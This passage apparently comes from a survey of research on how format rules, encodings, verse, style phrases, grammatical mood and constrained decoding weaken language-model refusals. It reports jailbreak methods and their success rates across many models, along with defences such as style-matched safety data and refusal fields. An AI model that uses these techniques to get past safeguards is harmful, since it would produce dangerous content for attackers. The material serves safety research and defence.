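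The form of a refusal is also partly separate from the decision to refuse. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) reports that when researchers removed parts of the refusal signal in Gemma-2-9B-IT, formal refusals in one set of prompts fell from 65 to 40 percent, while deflections, in which the model changes the subject or reframes the request, rose from 35 to 50 percent. The remaining 10 percent of responses were neither. A model that loses its usual way of declining may still be able to decline in another way, as the worked example assumes.

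Results from recent models show how much depends on training. Tan, Hu and Lee (2026), in *Structured Visual Narratives Undermine Safety Alignment in Multimodal Large Language Models*, sent 200 harmful requests to 20 models, once as plain text and once with rules that suppress refusals. They also sent 100 harmless requests on sensitive topics, and automatic judges helped label the responses. These are some of the results:

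| Model | Harmful requests, plain | Harmful requests, with rules |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 19.0% | 95.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 14.5% | 86.0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 6.5% | 12.5% |
| GPT-5 | 4.5% | 7.5% |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 3.0% | 2.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 29.0% | 21.0% |

Qwen2.5-VL 72B normally refused 34 percent of the harmless requests but none under the rules, so the rules seem to have removed its refusals whether or not a request was harmful. Gemini 3 Pro Preview refused 18 percent of the harmless requests normally and 25 percent under the rules, and it also answered fewer of the harmful requests under them. The rules may have been a warning sign for that model, but this interpretation is tentative because the differences are only seven or eight percentage points.

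GPT-5 mini refused in two replies, but in different ways. In one, it changed its usual opening, "Sorry — I can't help", to "Apologies, that request won't be fulfilled". In the other, it began "I can't help" anyway, apparently ignoring the prompt's rules. Wei and colleagues may still be right that making a model larger does not by itself remove the conflict between objectives, but in several newer models training has largely resolved that conflict in favour of refusing, at least for this kind of prompt.

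Both mechanisms probably operate, in proportions that depend on the rule and the model. Losing the words for a refusal cannot explain why a ban on refusals would make a model refuse more. The effect of an exam instruction is also hard to explain as a hint about the user's wishes.

### Reasoning traces under refusal suppression

A reasoning model's intermediate text sometimes shows the conflict between safety and format rules. Tan and colleagues read a small number of traces from a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model responding to harmful requests under refusal suppression. The model repeatedly identified a request as harmful but still tried to follow the format rules. In one trace, it considered a plain refusal, then noted that this might break a rule against beginning with "I". Several traces alternated between the safety rule and the format rule without settling on either.

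These traces closely fit the competing-objectives explanation, since the model treats the format rule as an obstacle to refusing, not as evidence that the request is acceptable. But they are weak evidence, because Tan and colleagues inspected one model by hand and did not measure how often the pattern occurred or how it affected the outcome. They offer the pattern as a hypothesis for larger studies.

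The text of a reasoning trace may also have little influence on the decision. In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) tested four open-weight reasoning models. They trained a simple classifier to predict whether a model would refuse or comply, using its internal state at the first token of its reasoning. Given one response that ended in refusal and one that ended in compliance, the classifier ranked them correctly 84 to 95 percent of the time. The first word of the reasoning was almost useless for predicting the outcome.

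Ri and colleagues also cut the reasoning off after a fifth of its length and sampled several new endings, which usually led to the same outcome. They then looked at passages where the reasoning seemed to switch between refusing and complying. About 74 percent of these passages occurred when the outcome was already nearly fixed, meaning that at least 95 percent of the final responses sampled from that point agreed.

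They did not study refusal suppression separately, so traces with long arguments about banned words might be an exception. If they are not, those arguments mostly come after the outcome is settled. The classifier's signal appeared near the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything. A format rule may therefore have much of its effect while the model is still processing the prompt, earlier than if the outcome depended simply on competition between opening words.

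## How style and grammar influence the decision to refuse

The wording of a prompt can influence the decision to refuse before the model writes its first token. The second hypothesis of Wei and colleagues, mismatched generalization, is that such effects arise because pretraining covers far more varied text than safety training does. A model can therefore learn to understand requests in an unusual form without learning to refuse harmful ones in that form.

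The hypothesis predicts that refusals are most likely to fail when a request takes a form that the model can handle but that safety training rarely covered. Ordinary requests are fairly safe because safety training covered many like them, and requests the model cannot read are safe because it cannot answer them.

### Encoded requests and encoded answers

Wei and colleagues tested this with Base64, a standard way to encode text as letters and digits. They took the same 32 harmful requests they had used to test format rules and encoded the request, demanded an encoded answer, or did both. The table shows how many requests got an on-topic response from the two models of spring 2023.

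| Request | Answer demanded | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | No special form | 3% | 0% |
| Plain | Encoded | 6% | 3% |
| Encoded | No special form | 9% | 0% |
| Encoded | Encoded | 34% | 38% |

A demand for an encoded answer is a format override. On its own, it added only one success out of 32 on each model, which could easily be chance. Encoding only the request added two on GPT-4 and none on Claude. Encoding both the request and the answer brought 11 successes on GPT-4 and 12 on Claude, far more than the sum of the separate effects.

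Wei and colleagues suggest that the text a model has already written helps steer it towards a refusal. If it answers an encoded request in plain English, its opening words bring it back to the kind of text that safety training covered. An encoded answer does not have this effect. They also judged that encoding the request matters more than encoding the answer, but the counts (3 against 2 on GPT-4, 0 against 1 on Claude) are too close to support a ranking.

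When the request and answer were both encoded, 91 percent of responses from the smaller GPT-3.5 Turbo were unclear, mostly because the model lacked the ability to understand the request. Wei and colleagues concluded that larger models can have new weaknesses, because safety training has to cover each additional form a model learns to read.

### Requests in verse

Verse is a good way to test the hypothesis because pretraining data contain a lot of it and safety training presumably contains little. *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models* (2025) reported that harmful requests written in verse often got past the safeguards of 25 leading models. *From Adversarial Poetry to Adversarial Tales* (2026) attributes this result mainly to mismatched generalization, and a similar result for folk tales mainly to competing objectives. It adds that both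 mechanisms probably operate at once.

In *Metaphor Is Not All Attention Needs*, Sorokoletova, Giarrusso and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause in one open model, Qwen3-14B. They sent it 1,197 harmful requests in prose and 1,200 in verse. It gave unsafe replies to 10 percent of the prose requests and 47 percent of the verse ones.

The researchers then changed one poetic device at a time in 30 pairs, removing it from the poems and adding it to the prose. A single change altered the outcome in about 16 percent of cases on average, so no one device was responsible. Removing rhyme turned 5 of 30 unsafe replies into refusals. Adding rhyme to prose turned 7 of 30 refusals into unsafe replies, but in all seven the writer had to replace explicit words with synonyms to make the rhyme. When the researchers put the explicit words back into the poems and took them out of the prose, the outcomes changed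 consistently.

The model that turned the prose into verse also had instructions to disguise each request, so the poems combined unusual form with indirect wording. Part of the effect of verse therefore comes from vocabulary, and a poem that named its subject plainly might not have worked as well.

Sorokoletova and colleagues also examined *attention*, the weights that determine how strongly a model draws on each earlier token as it writes the next one. From these weights, a simple classifier could tell whether a request was in verse or prose with 98.5 percent accuracy. Within either format, it could predict whether the reply would be unsafe with only about 66 percent accuracy, compared with about 50 percent for guessing. The model evidently distinguishes verse from prose, so a failure to recognise the format does not explain the unsafe replies. However, the analysis covers only attention,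 and other parts of the network may detect harm.

### Why familiar styles can also cause trouble

*When Style Breaks Safety* (Xiao, Tonekaboni and colleagues, 2025) found that common style phrases can weaken refusals, as unfamiliar forms can. A request such as "Create a list of healthy snacks" combines a style phrase, "Create a list of", with a subject, "healthy snacks". Many harmful requests in safety benchmarks have the same structure.

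The researchers collected 2,134 harmful requests from seven benchmarks. They had GPT-4o reduce each one to its subject, using only words from the original, and sent both versions to 36 models. Of these, 32 complied more often with the original requests, which included the style phrase. The increase was largest in Mistral's models and small or negative in the Gemma and Llama families, and it was not significantly related to a model's size or release date.

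This comparison does not isolate style perfectly. "Healthy snacks" is not a request, so a model might respond with a general remark. Some of the shortened versions also lost real content, such as a demand for detailed instructions or a condition about which tools were available. A model might comply more often with the original prompt because it asks for more.

Xiao and colleagues avoided some of these problems in a smaller experiment that added the same six style instructions to each of 50 harmful subjects. Across the 36 models, asking for Shakespearean English raised the attack success rate by an average of 28.7 percentage points. Asking for a news story raised it by 13.4 points, a poem by 10.2, a legal document by 5.1, a code function by 3.5 and a list by 1.5. "Create a list" also turns a bare subject into a request but had hardly any effect, so the missing request probably explains little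 of the main result.

Of the six styles, the list instruction had the smallest effect and the Shakespearean one the largest, even though lists must be far more common than Shakespearean English in the data that developers use for tuning. This order is hard to explain by familiarity alone and is closer to what mismatched generalization predicts.

Two other findings do suggest that familiarity matters. In the Olmo family, whose training data are public, the style phrases that made a harmful request succeed shared more word pairs with the instruction-tuning data than the phrases that failed. Models that paid more attention to the style phrase than to the subject also tended to show a larger rise in how often harmful requests succeeded. Across 35 models, the rank correlation was a moderate 0.456, where 0 means no relation and 1 means that the two rankings match exactly. The association disappeared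 in two of the seven benchmarks, and Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that researchers disagree about how much attention weights explain.

### Training on a single style

To test whether exposure to a style can cause the weakness, Xiao and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, training the finished model further on different versions of a small dataset. Each version contained 1,000 harmless instructions with answers. Every instruction asked for a list in one version and a poem in another. Other versions kept the original mixture of styles or had no style phrases. The researchers then tested each resulting model on the 2,134 harmful requests in every style.

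All of the fine-tuning weakened refusals somewhat, as harmless fine-tuning often does. But the attack success rate rose most when the test style matched the training style. A model trained on harmless poems became especially likely to comply with harmful requests for poems. Training on lists also weakened refusals in other styles, while training on the original mixture weakened refusals the least. Replacing some of the styled instructions with plain ones reduced the effect. Whether the style phrase came at the beginning or the end made little difference.

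The model seems to have learned that requests for lists are harmless, whatever their wording. After it was trained on "Create a list", a differently worded request for a list still raised the success rate considerably. A request that began with "Create" but did not ask for a list raised it much less. *Unleashing the Unseen* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that harmless training data in a uniform answer format can weaken refusals, although some formats weaken them far more than others.

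If this explanation is right, adding a few refusals in the same style to the fine-tuning data should prevent the damage. SafeStyle, the defence that Xiao and colleagues propose, adds 50 safety examples rewritten to match the style of the rest of the data. The table shows how fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 10,000 harmless instructions in one style changed the attack success rate, in percentage points, on harmful requests in that style.

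| Style | No safety examples | Ordinary safety examples | SafeStyle |
|---|---|---|---|
| List | +28.0 | −3.2 | −3.6 |
| Poem | +39.4 | +16.6 | −1.5 |
| News story | +34.2 | +4.5 | −8.2 |
| Legal document | +56.7 | +9.6 | −8.6 |
| Shakespearean English | +13.2 | −6.9 | −34.0 |
| Code function | +36.0 | −1.7 | −8.4 |

Safety examples help in any style, but matching the style helps much more for poems, legal documents and Shakespearean English, though it makes little difference for lists. The fine-tuned models performed harmless tasks about as well as models with other defences.

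SafeStyle's advantage is smaller under less artificial conditions. When the researchers fine-tuned the same model on Dolly, a real dataset with many styles, the success rate rose by 41.6 points without safety examples, but fell by 3.7 points with ordinary safety examples and by 4.5 with SafeStyle. After training on news stories or legal documents, SafeStyle's lead was also under one point on the original harmful requests and on the average of all six styles. SafeStyle is therefore most useful for adapting a model to one known style, as a publisher of legal summaries might, rather than for protecting a general chatbot against unanticipated styles.

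### The same request in eight grammatical forms

Style phrases say something about the answer a user wants. Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026), in *Mood Matters*, changed only the grammar of the request. They started with 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones that look harmful, all in the imperative. Llama 3.3 rewrote each in seven other forms. For the harmless instruction "Explain how to bake bread", the other forms might be:

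- present question: "How do people bake bread?"
- past question: "How did people bake bread?"
- future question: "How will people bake bread?"
- passive question: "How is bread baked?"
- declarative: "I would like to know how to bake bread."
- conditional: "If someone wanted to bake bread, how would they do it?"
- nominalised, with a noun in place of the verb: "An explanation of the process of bread-making."

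The researchers tested 16 chat models from eight families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They tried each request ten times and counted it as a success if at least one attempt produced harmful content. The conditional was the most successful form on every model. The smallest gap between its success rate and that of the imperative was 15 percentage points, for the 70-billion-parameter version of Tulu 3, and the largest was 71, for the 8-billion-parameter version of Apertus. In three of the families, the larger model had the larger gap.

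Counting a request as successful if any of ten attempts works magnifies small weaknesses. A model that complies one time in ten would comply at least once in ten independent attempts with probability 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 percent. On the small model Gemma 2 2B, the gap was 60 points with ten attempts but 24 points when the model gave only its most probable answer. The vulnerability is real by either measure, but a typical conditional request does not necessarily get a harmful answer.

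Andriushchenko and Flammarion had shown that models often answer harmful questions phrased in the past tense. Their rewriting also changed commands into questions, so it was unclear which change made the models comply. Klerings and colleagues separated the two changes and found that attacks succeeded more often when a command became a question, and more often still when the question moved from the present to the past tense.

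Changing a request's grammar can also change its apparent purpose. A question about how people did something may sound like history, and a conditional may sound hypothetical. A model could therefore be responding partly to the apparent purpose, even though the judge found the answers harmful.

### What happens inside the model

A model might comply with a conditional request because it fails to notice the harm, or because it notices but does not refuse. Klerings and colleagues tried to distinguish these possibilities with a simple probe. For each layer of the network, they averaged the model's internal activity on harmful imperatives, and did the same for harmless ones. The probe then classified a new request by which average it resembled more:

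score = similarity to the harmful average − similarity to the harmless average

The probe classified a prompt as harmful if the prompt's average score across the layers was positive. It was right about 70 percent of the time on imperatives outside its training data, and about as often on the other seven forms. So the internal signal of harm did not weaken much when the grammar changed, even though refusals became less frequent.

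However, 70 percent is only moderately better than the 50 percent expected from guessing. The result shows that grammar does not erase the signal the probe measures, but not that the models recognise harm reliably. It is still consistent with the finding by Zhao, Huang and colleagues, described earlier, that models represent harm and refusal separately.

The researchers next looked for grammatical features that influence refusal. They used a *sparse autoencoder*, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into many features, some of which people can interpret. They searched the early layers of Gemma 2 2B for features that would strengthen the refusal signal and that differed between imperatives and conditionals. The most influential feature responded to imperative verbs and expressions of command.

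They then strengthened this feature while the model read requests in the other seven forms. The model now refused every harmful request it had previously answered. Strengthening three randomly chosen features by the same amount produced a refusal in only 18 percent of cases on average. Weakening the imperative feature had a smaller effect. Of the 100 harmful imperatives the model had refused, it now answered 23, but only 8 of these answers were harmful.

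Strengthening the feature also made the model refuse 49 to 66 percent of the harmless requests that looked harmful, depending on their grammatical form. But the feature does not cause refusals by itself. In a separate test on 60 everyday requests, three models almost never refused an imperative. Klerings and colleagues conclude that refusal depends on the combination of apparent harm and grammatical form. They found similar features in Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1.

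The perfect result from strengthening the feature is weaker evidence than it seems, because the researchers chose the feature partly for how much it increased the refusal signal. Weakening the feature is a more independent test, and 92 of the 100 imperatives still got no harmful answer. Klerings and colleagues overstate the role of syntax when they call it a necessary condition for refusal, because Gemma 2 2B also refused 98 percent of harmful requests phrased as declaratives. They suggest that declaratives and imperatives may both state the harmful intention more openly.

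### More varied grammar in safety training

The grammatical effect probably comes from the training data. Klerings and colleagues examined the prompts used to tune Olmo 3, Apertus and Tulu 3. Between 59 and 87 percent of the prompts ended with an imperative sentence, depending on the model and the training stage, and the rest ended with a question. About 96 percent were in the active voice.

To test whether this imbalance causes the problem, the researchers trained three models from the same Llama base model, each on a tenth of Tulu's instruction-tuning data. One model got no safety examples. For the other two, safety examples made up 1 percent of the data, written only in the imperative for one model and in a mixture of forms for the other. The table shows the share of harmful requests that succeeded at least once in ten attempts.

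| Form of the request | No safety examples | Imperative only | Mixed forms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imperative | 38% | 0% | 23% |
| Declarative | 27% | 5% | 7% |
| Present question | 69% | 38% | 10% |
| Future question | 76% | 40% | 11% |
| Passive question | 76% | 49% | 13% |
| Nominalised | 68% | 56% | 10% |
| Past question | 86% | 58% | 10% |
| Conditional | 90% | 85% | 8% |

This is the strongest evidence in the study, because the training data changed while the base model stayed the same. Refusals learned from imperatives carried over well to declaratives, partly to questions and hardly at all to conditionals. Training on a mix of grammatical forms cut the success rate of harmful requests phrased as conditionals, previously the most successful form, from 85 to 8 percent. Scores on general tests of knowledge, reasoning and instruction following stayed about the same.

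But the imperative rose from 0 to 23 percent and became the new worst form, so the worst case improved from 85 to 23 percent, not to 8. Klerings and colleagues plausibly attribute this to the mixture, which contained fewer imperative safety examples, while most of the harmless instructions were still imperative and taught the model to comply. They suspect that more training data would reduce the problem, and they present the experiment as evidence about the cause, not as a finished remedy.

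Qi and colleagues developed a defence against supplied openings that trains a model to break off a harmful answer. It helps much less here, reducing the worst grammatical gap in Gemma 2 9B only from 25 to 19 points. Training a model to refuse later in an answer does not ensure that it identifies every kind of request it should refuse.

### Sentence patterns tied to subjects

Models can also associate grammar with a topic. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) studied patterns such as "adverb, verb, name, verb", which fits the question "Where is Paris located?" If most training questions about geography follow one pattern, a model may treat that pattern as a sign of geography.

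The researchers fine-tuned OLMo 2 models of three sizes on 21,606 examples, deliberately giving each type of fact, such as a person's birthplace or a book's genre, its own sentence pattern. The largest model then completed 94 percent of the facts correctly in their usual pattern, but only 40 percent when the sentence followed the pattern of another subject. The meaning was the same, so the model was relying heavily on the pattern.

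The model also gave the original answer when the pattern stayed but the meaning changed. When the researchers replaced key words with their opposites, it still gave that answer 93 percent of the time, although a reader would no longer expect it. In an extreme case, a model replied "France" to the nonsensical question "Quickly sit Paris clouded?" But when random words filled the grammatical slots like this, the three models gave the original answer only 13 to 24 percent of the time.

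The evidence is weaker for models the researchers did not train. They sorted question patterns by whether the model had answered correctly, then tested new versions of both groups. But a model will usually do worse on variants of questions it got wrong, whatever the reason. The researchers also could not confirm what data GPT-4o was trained on.

Shaib and colleagues then tested whether a sentence pattern could affect refusals. OLMo-2-7B-Instruct refused 40 percent of 1,000 harmful requests. When they added a phrase from a set of reasoning exercises before each request, the model refused 2.5 percent. The training data for those exercises contained no refusals, so the model may have learned to always answer text of this kind.

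But other results suggest that the grammatical pattern was not the main cause. Replacing the phrase's words with synonyms while keeping its pattern returned the refusal rate to 36 percent. The original phrase also asked for a particular kind of explanation, so it changed the task as well as the grammar. Phrases from mathematics exercises raised the refusal rate in eight of ten conditions, to as much as 79 percent. The study gives good evidence that models can associate grammatical patterns with subjects, but only suggestive evidence that this makes them less likely to refuse.

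### Are unfamiliar and over-familiar forms rival explanations?

According to the mismatched generalization explanation, safeguards fail on forms that safety training missed. Xiao and colleagues attribute the failures to forms that appear too often in the harmless instructions used for training. The two explanations are compatible because they concern different parts of the training data. If a form is common in harmless instructions and rare in safety examples, both predict weaker safeguards.

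A rough way to combine them is to ask what a model would learn if it judged requests only by their form. For each form, the relevant quantity would be:

share refused = refused examples / (refused examples + answered examples)

If tuning includes 10,000 requests for poems and trains the model to answer all of them, the share of refusals is zero, and the model learns to treat the form as a sign that it should comply. Adding 50 refusals raises the share to only 0.5 percent, but the model then learns that it should refuse some poem requests, so it has to consider the subject too. Tuning may include no Base64 requests, in which case the share is undefined and the model has to rely on what it learned from other forms.

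Real models must consider more than form, because otherwise they would refuse nearly all requests in some forms and none in others. Still, this simple picture fits several results that neither explanation accounts for alone. A request for Shakespearean English had a larger effect than a request for a list, which over-familiarity cannot explain. A lack of familiarity also cannot explain why practice with harmless poems made harmful requests for poems more successful. Imperatives are the most familiar form, but models usually refuse harmful ones, presumably because safety training includes many of them.

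Klerings and colleagues found both effects in one experiment. Conditionals were dangerous when safety training left them out, and imperatives became more dangerous when safety training included fewer of them but the harmless imperatives remained. They also surveyed training data and found that the safety examples for Olmo 3 and Tulu 3 had a more even mixture of commands and questions than the rest of the data, yet both models were sensitive to grammar. This also suggests that covering a form in safety training may not be enough if harmless examples in other forms greatly outnumber it.

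The explanations are therefore compatible, but they suggest different priorities for developers. If unfamiliar forms are the main danger, developers should include safety examples in a wider range of forms. If over-familiar forms are the main danger, they should add refusals in the forms where harmless examples are most concentrated. An experiment could show how much each matters by independently varying the number of harmless and refused examples in the same form.

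### From the form of the request to the form of the answer

Most of this evidence concerns how people phrase a request, whereas a format override concerns the form of the answer. Klerings and colleagues changed the grammar of the question but did not ask for conditional sentences in reply. In the verse experiment, each poem had to state that the answer should not rhyme. These studies therefore cannot show what happens when a user asks a plain question and demands an answer in verse or without articles.

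Some of the reasoning carries over, because a format override is also part of the prompt. "Explain this as a sonnet" changes the request as well as the answer. If a model has learned to associate such instructions with harmless tasks, the override could weaken its tendency to refuse while it is still processing the prompt. This would fit Ri and colleagues' finding that the outcome is often predictable before a model begins to reason.

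The six style instructions in the experiment by Xiao and colleagues are the most direct evidence, since each asks for a particular form of answer. Their effects ranged from 1.5 to 28.7 points, so we shouldn't expect every format override to weaken refusals by a similar amount. The experiment also cannot separate the effect of reading the instruction from the effect of writing in the requested style. The Base64 test did vary the request and the answer separately, and asking for an unusual answer mattered mainly when the request was unusual too. But that test used only 32 requests and models from 2023.

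Comparing languages partly tests how the form of an answer affects refusal. *ACTR* (2026) describes reasoning models that recognised a risk while reasoning in English but gave an unsafe answer in another language. Recognising harm in one form of text evidently does not guarantee a refusal in another. Further safety training also improved the models' behaviour in Swahili, Javanese, Bulgarian and Vietnamese, although it included none of these languages. Safety can therefore generalise to new forms of output, at least between languages.

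As the earlier worked example showed, a format rule weakens safeguards most when a model has learned only one way to refuse. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) compared training a model on a fixed refusal, on a fixed but unrelated sentence, and on safety responses written for each request. Learning the fixed refusal resembled learning the unrelated sentence. A model trained on a fixed refusal may learn to reproduce its wording without learning much about how to decline a particular request, and it would have little practice declining in a table or a poem.

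How much style and grammar influence the decision to refuse depends on the model's age. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) examined 144 refusals in which GPT-4o gave no reason and found that 72 percent were identical. Two Llama 3.1 models also relied on a single formula, while newer models gave more varied refusals with reasons.

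## When software enforces the output format

Asking a model for JSON makes other replies less likely, but the model can still write "I can't help with that". Constrained decoding makes replies outside the required format impossible, because software blocks any token that a formal grammar forbids. The format rule in the earlier worked example cut the weight of the usual refusals fiftyfold, but enforcement cuts the weight of any refusal the grammar forbids to zero. A model that would otherwise refuse a request 99.9 percent of the time will never refuse it if the grammar offers no way to decline.

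### How constrained decoding works

The developer describes the format as a grammar, or as a schema, which lists the fields of a JSON record and the kind of value each may hold. Software turns the schema into a grammar. Before each new token, it then goes through four steps, which Li, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification*, set out in detail:

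1. A parser, a program that checks text against a grammar, reads the reply so far and keeps track of its position. It stores this as a stack, a list of the structures that are still open. Halfway through a name in a JSON record, for example, the stack shows an open record and an open piece of quoted text.
2. From the stack, the software works out which tokens could come next and still leave some way to finish a valid text. Llama 3 has about 128,000 tokens in its vocabulary and Gemma 3 about 262,000, so checking each one separately is slow. Li and colleagues save time by working out most of this in advance.
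3. The software applies a mask, which sets the probability of every other token to zero.
4. It rescales the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1, and picks a token.

Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, write the last two steps as a formula. If x is the prompt and y₁ … yₜ₋₁ are the tokens so far, the new probability of a permitted token yₜ is

P_C(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) = P(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) / Zₜ

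and the probability of any other token is 0. Zₜ is the total probability that the model gave to all the permitted tokens. When Zₜ is 0.95, the mask changes little. When it is 0.05, the software is choosing among continuations that the model considered unlikely.

Because the mask works one token at a time, it can turn a refusal into a valid answer. Suppose the output must be the name of a dessert from a menu that includes "Ice cream", and the model starts to write "I can't choose". The software may allow the token "I" because it could begin "Ice cream". The model can then only finish that name, so it orders ice cream even though it had started to decline.

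### A form with no way to decline

Suppose a teacher uses a form to ask a language model which of four pupils forgot to water the class plant, and the form accepts only A, B, C or D. The model has no information about the pupils, so it would normally reply "I can't tell". The table shows invented probabilities for the first token of its reply.

| First token | No enforcement | Only A–D allowed | E allowed but not mentioned | E allowed and listed in the question |
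|---|---|---|---|---|
| I (as in "I can't tell") | 89% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| A | 4% | 40% | 36% | 6% |
| B | 3% | 30% | 27% | 4% |
| C | 2% | 20% | 18% | 3% |
| D | 1% | 10% | 9% | 1% |
| E | 1% | 0% | 9% | 86% |

When the software allows only A to D, Z is 0.10, so each letter becomes ten times as probable. If the software always picks the most probable token, it enters pupil A as the one to blame. The completed form doesn't show that the model would almost certainly have declined without the restriction.

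Allowing a fifth answer, E for "I can't tell", helps little if the question doesn't mention it, because the model is then unlikely to write E. The last column assumes that listing E in the question moves 59 percentage points of probability from "I" to "E" before the mask applies. The model can then decline to answer in a form that the software accepts.

Under enforcement, a model may still decline less often than when it writes freely, even if the grammar includes an option to decline. *Repair, Not Improvement* (Lee, 2026) tested three Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, which had to choose one of ten tools or answer "None". Both the prompt and the grammar always included "None". The test used 200 requests that one of the tools could handle and the same 200 requests with that tool missing, in English and Korean. In four of the six combinations of model and language, the models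 correctly answered "None" clearly less often under enforcement than when they wrote freely, by up to 29.5 percentage points. The other two combinations showed no clear difference.

Part of that loss came from limiting the model to a one-line answer. To isolate the grammar, Lee also compared one-line answers with and without it. For the smallest model in English, the grammar cut correct uses of "None" from 59 to 35.5 percent but raised correct choices of a tool from 16.5 to 43 percent. In Korean, it raised correct uses of "None" by 19.5 points, mostly by replacing unreadable output with a readable answer. These models were declining because no tool fitted, so the result may not carry over to refusals of harmful requests. It also may not carry over to larger models.

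### Harmful questions with only harmful options

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When Choices Become Risks*, studied whether models still refuse harmful questions when none of the answer choices is safe. People wrote 300 harmful questions in Chinese, 60 in each of five categories such as fraud and violence, and translated them into English. Each question had four harmful options and no option to refuse. The researchers sent the questions to 14 models in seven formats, which ranged from an open question, to a demand to choose an option and explain the choice, to demands for further detail. GPT-4o judged the responses, and people decided the cases where its verdicts differed. A response that gave only the letter of an option did not count as a success.

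No software enforced the choice, so every model could still refuse in its usual words, but many did not. On the Chinese questions, GPT-4o's attack success rate rose from 1 percent for open questions to 31 percent when asked to choose and explain, and DeepSeek-V3.2's rose from 0 to 72.3 percent. The rates for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 stayed below 6 percent. On a stricter measure that counts only responses with concrete harmful content, the average across all models rose from 4.7 to 53.4 percent in Chinese and from 5.0 to 51.7 percent in English. Many models went back to refusing more often when the prompt also asked for a detailed procedure, perhaps because that made the harm more obvious.

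Much of the effect came from the harmful options, not from the multiple-choice form alone. When the researchers kept the harmful questions but replaced the options with harmless ones, the stricter rate in four models fell from 27–71 percent to 2 percent or less. The models still chose an option, but it no longer gave them anything harmful to explain. The harmful options had contributed partly by supplying content that the model would otherwise have had to produce itself.

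Questions written by models were much more effective. GPT-5's highest rate was 4.3 percent on the questions written by people, but 82.7 percent on Chinese questions it had written itself. Chen and colleagues warn that the model-written questions may be less direct or less clearly harmful, and they did not apply the stricter measure to them.

Adding a fifth option, "I refuse to answer", helped most of the models tested. The table shows attack success rates on the English questions when the model had to choose and explain.

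| Model | Four harmful options | With a refusal option |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 4.3% | 0.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 4.7% | 0.3% |
| GPT-4o | 34.3% | 1.3% |
| Qwen3-Max | 66.0% | 1.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 96.7% | 6.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70.0% | 64.7% |

Llama chose the refusal option in only 2 percent of cases. In another 33.3 percent, it ignored the options and refused in its own words. Software that restricted its output to the five option letters would have made those refusals impossible, so a test without that restriction can overstate how safe a model is when software controls its output.

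Training can also teach a model to refuse in this format. Chen and colleagues first fine-tuned the same Llama model only on refusals of harmful multiple-choice questions, and it began to refuse harmless ones too. They then trained it on 210 harmful questions with refusals and 210 harmless questions with answers. On 60 new harmful questions, the attack's success rate fell from 65 percent to zero, and the model refused none of 60 new harmless ones. This was a small test on one model, but it fits the earlier account of how a model learns from form, because the mixed examples kept the model from treating the format itself as a sign that it should refuse.

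Zhang, Lu and Li (2026) found in *Grammar-Constrained Decoding Can Jailbreak LLMs into Generating Malicious Code* that using software to enforce a grammar can also weaken a model's safeguards.

### Leaving room for a refusal

The main commercial services keep refusals outside the format. According to OpenAI's developer guide *Structured Outputs*, a model may still refuse for safety reasons when a schema is in force. The refusal then arrives in a separate field, where a program can detect it. OpenAI's launch post for the feature, *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (August 2024), already describes this field.

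Anthropic's *Structured outputs* describes a similar arrangement for Claude. A refusal takes precedence over the schema, and the response lists "refusal" as the reason the model stopped. The response still has the usual code for a successful request, so a program that checks only for errors will miss the refusal. The grammar does not apply to Claude's reasoning, so the model can consider whether to refuse before the format restricts it.

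These arrangements help only if the model refuses, and only on services that provide them. A developer who runs an open model with an ordinary grammar checker has to write a grammar that includes a way to decline. Even on a commercial service, safety refusals do not cover the many harmless cases that have no answer. OpenAI warns that a model will try to fill in the schema even when the input has nothing to do with it, and may make things up. Its guide suggests telling the model to return empty values or a set sentence then. A schema can also let a field hold "null", meaning no value.

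An empty field doesn't show why it is empty, but a separate status field could distinguish "answered", "not enough information" and "declined". The model writes the fields in order, so if the status comes first, the model has to choose whether to answer before it writes any of the answer. OpenAI's service follows the order in the schema. Anthropic's puts required fields before optional ones, so a developer who wants the status first should make it a required field.

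Someone also has to check the meaning of the completed record, since a grammar checks only its form. Chavan (2026), in *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs*, gave five small models 14 tasks. Without enforcement, between 78.6 and 100 percent of each model's outputs matched the schema, and with enforcement all of them did. But one model left out the second of two requested actions, an omission the schema allowed. Another wrote an email whose whole text was "1. 2. 3. 4. 5." *The Constraint Tax* (2026) calls the general problem "wrong answer, valid schema".

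A program can catch some of these errors by comparing the values with the source text or with a plausible range. A safety check, such as an output classifier, should read the fields together, because a harmful answer spread over several fields may look harmless in each one. Developers should also avoid counting every valid record as a success, since the record that wrongly blamed pupil A in the class plant example was valid.

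### What strict formats do to answer quality

Asking a model for a format can make its answers worse even when no software enforces it. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) tested ten models on questions in mathematics, science and logic, which they answered either freely or in JSON, XML, Markdown or LaTeX. Across the six open models, asking for a format lowered accuracy by an average of 3.9 percentage points, and enforcing it lowered accuracy by about 1.6 more. Accuracy barely fell when three newer closed models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano, were asked for a format. But when software enforced XML, GPT-5.4 nano's accuracy in mathematics fell by 59 points, because it often filled the answer field with placeholder text instead of doing the calculation.

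Nguyen and colleagues also blame the request more than the enforcement. They compared enforced and free output from eleven open models, keeping the prompt and the expected format the same. Enforcement generally matched or improved accuracy. Their proof follows from the formula above. For a fixed line of reasoning, the probability of the correct answer becomes

P_C(correct answer) = P(correct answer) / (Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Z_T)

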